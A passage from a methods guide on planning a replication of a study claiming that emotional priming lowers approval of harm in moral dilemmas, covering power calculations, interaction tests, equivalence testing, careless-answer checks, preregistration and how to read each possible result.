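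One way to estimate the other techniques' effects on moral judgment is to assume they are proportional to the techniques' effects on reasoning problems. The emotion induction lowered reasoning scores by 0.53 and 5-second time pressure lowered them by 0.46, so time pressure should lower approval of harm by 0.30 × 0.46 ÷ 0.53 = 0.26. The last column is for testing whether a technique changes judgments of harm more than judgments of beneficence, which requires more participants.

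| Technique | Effect on reasoning (d) | Expected effect on harm (d) | People per group: harm alone | People per group: harm against beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion induction | 0.53 | 0.30 | 175 | 315 |
| 5-second time pressure | 0.46 | 0.26 | 230 | 420 |
| Memory task, five dots | 0.23 | 0.13 | 930 | 1,670 |
| Debiasing training | 0.58 | 0.33 (upwards) | 145 | 260 |
| Reason induction | 0.01 | about 0 | – | – |

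There are good reasons to doubt the assumption of proportional shrinkage. If some people in the emotion group chose tempting answers because the researchers seemed to want them, 0.53 is too high an estimate of how much their thinking changed. A technique might also affect moral judgments and answers to logic puzzles to different degrees.

The table is also based on the assumption that the emotion text caused the whole original difference of 0.30. If each prime caused half of it, the emotion group would differ from the unprimed group by only 0.15, and detecting that would take about 700 people per group.

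The average effects that Rehren found for sacrificial dilemmas are even smaller, at 0.06 overall and 0.11 where manipulation checks succeeded. Detecting them would take about 4,360 and 1,300 people per group, respectively. The retest must therefore be designed so that a null result is informative.

### Comparing harm with beneficence

The original claim is that the prime changes one score but not the other, which is an interaction. As the methods blog Data Colada points out, researchers often test such claims badly, concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose that, with 175 people per group, the emotion text lowers harm scores by 0.30 (p = .005) and beneficence scores by 0.15 (p = .16). If the two scores are nearly uncorrelated, the 0.15 difference between the effects is far from significant.

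The same warning applies to comparing techniques. To claim that the emotion induction works and time pressure doesn't, researchers need to compare those two groups with each other.

When each of the four averages comes from a different group of people, showing that an effect disappears takes twice as many people per group as showing the effect. There are also twice as many groups, so the total sample has to be four times as large. If the effect shrinks by only 70%, Data Colada calculates that the total sample has to be eight times as large as the one needed to show the effect.

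The required sample is smaller here because everyone answers both sets of statements. Researchers can subtract each person's beneficence score from their harm score and compare the groups' average differences. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the required sample is 2 × (1 − r) times the sample for harm alone. Kahane and colleagues found correlations of 0.04 and 0.14 among ordinary people. The last column of the table uses r = 0.1, which gives a multiplier of 1.8.

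That correlation could be higher in a primed sample. The reported results of Capraro and colleagues' first study fit a correlation near zero, but those of the second and third fit correlations of about 0.4 and 0.5, if their analysis accounted for each person giving two scores. At 0.5, testing the interaction would take no more people than testing harm alone, but planning for 0.1 is safer.

Underpowered interaction tests are common. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, examined 159 recent studies and found that the typical study had an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, describe replication projects in which only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They also give a formula for the chance that a significant result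 is true:

Chance = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + 0.05)

Here R is best read as the pre-study odds that the effect exists. If one in five proposed interactions is real, R is 1 to 4, or 0.25. A significant result then has an 80% chance of being true if the study has 80% power, but only a 47% chance if it has 18% power.

Sommet and colleagues show that one-sided tests increase power without adding participants, but such tests would be a poor choice here. Tinghög and colleagues found more approval in the switch dilemma under time pressure (66%) than after a forced wait (59%), and a one-sided test for the opposite effect could not detect such a result.

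### The smallest effect of interest

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that there is no effect. To conclude that any effect is too small to matter, researchers have to specify in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Capraro and colleagues concluded that the effect on beneficence was "either zero or too small to be of interest", but didn't specify what size would be of interest.

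Greene's account doesn't give a minimum, so the retest has to borrow one. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes the "small telescopes" approach, which uses the effect that the original study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out an effect of that size, the original study was too small to have provided good evidence for whatever remains. The original third study had about 230 people per group, which gives:

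d = 1.53 × √(2 ÷ 230) ≈ 0.14

With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. Such a difference could mean that one person in five moved by a full point on every harm statement. The chapter concedes that the one-in-three rule is arbitrary and recommends stating the limit in raw points, because a limit stated as d depends on how much scores vary in the new sample.

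The equivalence test then consists of two ordinary one-sided t-tests. One asks whether the difference is reliably above −0.2 and the other whether it is reliably below 0.2:

- t for the lower limit = (difference + 0.2) ÷ standard error
- t for the upper limit = (difference − 0.2) ÷ standard error

Suppose the emotion group scores 0.05 points lower on beneficence than the unprimed group, and the standard deviation is 1.4. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is 1.4 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) = 0.063. The t values against the limits of −0.2 and 0.2 points are 2.4 and −4.0. Both are beyond the cut-off of about 1.65 in size, so researchers can reject any effect of 0.2 points or more in either direction. With 175 people per group, the standard error is 0.15 and the first t value is 1.0, so the same difference would be inconclusive.

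Researchers should run the ordinary test as well, because the two together have four possible outcomes:

| Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Not significant | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Significant | Significant | There is an effect, but it is smaller than 0.2 points |
| Not significant | Significant | Any effect is smaller than 0.2 points |
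| Not significant | Not significant | Inconclusive |

*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* is a tutorial with worked examples. Three-sided testing is a newer method that extends the equivalence test, and Isager and Fitzgerald write that it does so without raising error rates or reducing power.

If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.2 points requires about 17.1 ÷ 0.133² ≈ 960 people per group. The 0.133 is 0.2 ÷ 1.5, and 17.1 replaces 15.7 because both tests must succeed. Detecting the memory task's expected effect requires a similar number, 930, so 1,000 people in each of the six rating groups would be enough for both.

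Even with this sample, the result may be inconclusive. If time pressure lowers approval by 0.06, the average Rehren reports, the equivalence test would succeed only about half the time. For the memory task, a sample of 1,000 per group also gives only about a 58% chance of detecting the difference between harm and beneficence, so that comparison is better treated as secondary.

### Where to put the performance check

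The software randomly assigns each recruit to one of the six conditions and then to either the moral statements or the reasoning problems. No one receives both, so the reasoning problems cannot affect responses to the moral statements.

The check needs a sample large enough to detect the effect of the weakest technique, the memory task. That effect is 0.23, so the check needs about 300 people per condition, or 1,800 in all. Participants answer Isler and Yilmaz's five problems and a few others in which the tempting answer is correct.

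The study also needs a check for careless answering among the people who rate the moral statements. Agreeing is the utilitarian answer to all nine statements, so random clicking pulls both scores towards 4. If the unprimed average for harm is about 3.35 and one person in ten clicks at random under the memory task, the average rises by 0.065 points, which would offset about a third of the expected drop of 0.2. Researchers can add two statements at the end that nearly everyone should reject, such as "It is right to harm an innocent person even if this helps nobody." More agreement with these in one group would suggest more careless answering in that group.

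The full study needs 6,000 people for the ratings, 1,800 for the check and 800 as predictors. Paying each person 62 pence, as Isler and Yilmaz paid most participants, would cost about £5,300 before the recruitment website's fees. That is poor pay for the training group, whose task takes 13 minutes.

A smaller version could keep only the unprimed, emotion, reason and time-pressure groups, with 420 people in each. Adding 100 people per condition for the check and 400 predictors for the emotion and no-instruction versions would bring the total to about 2,500. This version could test the interaction for time pressure, but it could rule out only effects larger than about 0.3 points.

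### Analysis and preregistration

The main analysis is by intention to treat, so it includes participants who answered late, forgot the dots or say they ignored the prime. Any attention check has to come before participants are assigned to conditions.

People who quit the study are harder to deal with. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, about 5% of those given five dots quit, compared with about 2% in the long training and fewer than 1% in the control group that went straight to the problems. If the missing 5% would have scored one point higher than the rest, their absence would lower the group's average by 0.05 points, a quarter of the smallest effect of interest. Telling everyone before assignment that the study may take up to 15 minutes should reduce the imbalance.

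The preregistration should include:

- the exact text of every screen, and how long each one stays up
- the sample size for each group and the rule for ending recruitment
- the main comparisons: each technique against no instruction on harm, and the emotion induction against no instruction on harm minus beneficence
- the limit of 0.2 points and the significance level for both kinds of test
- the treatment of late, missing and duplicate answers
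- the result that will count as a match between the predictions and the real answers
- the conclusion that each pattern of results will support

The last item matters most in a study with this many groups, because researchers could otherwise pick whichever technique gave the result they hoped for. With three indirect techniques, the chance that at least one gives a false positive could be as high as 14%. Researchers who want to claim that at least one of them works should correct for the three tests.

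Researchers who still worry that participants are trying to please them could add demand messages to the emotion and unprimed groups to put bounds on how much this contributes to the effect.

### What each pattern of results would mean

A technique "works" here if it moves approval of harm in the direction Greene's account predicts, and "fails" if the equivalence test rules out an effect of 0.2 points.

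| Explicit primes | Indirect techniques | Performance check | Predictions | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Fail | Shows changed reasoning | Match | Participants mostly acted out a lay theory |
| Work | Fail | Shows changed reasoning | Don't match | Feelings changed the judgments, but less deliberation didn't |
| Work | Work | Shows changed reasoning | Either | Intuition lowers approval of harm |
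| Work | Fail | Shows no change | Either | The study hasn't tested intuition |
| Work | Inconclusive | Shows changed reasoning | Either | The study needs more people |
| Work | Only time pressure and the memory task work | Shows changed reasoning | Either | Less deliberation matters, but extra deliberation adds little |
| Fail | Work | Shows changed reasoning | Either | Intuition matters, but these primes don't produce it |
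| Fail | Fail | Shows changed reasoning | Either | The original finding doesn't replicate |

The first row is the hardest to interpret because the emotion induction could work by arousing real feelings, which none of the indirect techniques is meant to do. Real feelings could still explain the effect even if people's predictions match the results, since people may be right about what emotion does. Predictions that are right about harm but wrong about beneficence would be evidence against the idea that participants were acting.

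The predictions matter less in the third row, because a memory task gives participants no instruction to act out. Acting may still explain part of the emotion induction's effect, and the size of that effect roughly indicates how much. Suppose the induction lowers approval of harm by 0.30 and time pressure lowers it by 0.10. If effects are proportional to changes in reasoning, less deliberation would account for 0.10 × 0.53 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.12, of the induction's 0.30. The other 0.18 would have to come from feelings, acting or persuasion.

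The original claim holds only if the emotion induction lowers harm scores more than beneficence scores in a direct comparison, and if the equivalence test rules out a change of 0.2 points in beneficence. If both scores fall, intuition may reduce agreement with demanding or unusual moral claims in general. If both move towards 4 under time pressure or the memory task, careless clicking is the first explanation to check.

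### Checklist for a published study

- What did participants read on every screen? Look for words such as "emotion" or "carefully", and for praise of one way of deciding.
- Was there a group with no instruction?
- Did the manipulation change performance on a task, or only what people said about their thinking?
- How many people did the researchers exclude after the manipulation, and does the result hold with everyone included?
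- If the paper says that one judgment changed and another didn't, did the researchers test the difference between the two effects?
- Were there at least 175 people per group for an expected effect of 0.30, and about 315 for an interaction of the kind tested here?
- If the paper reports no effect, what size of effect can its data rule out?
- Could people who had only read the prime have predicted the result?
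- Has another team found the same result with a time limit or a memory task?
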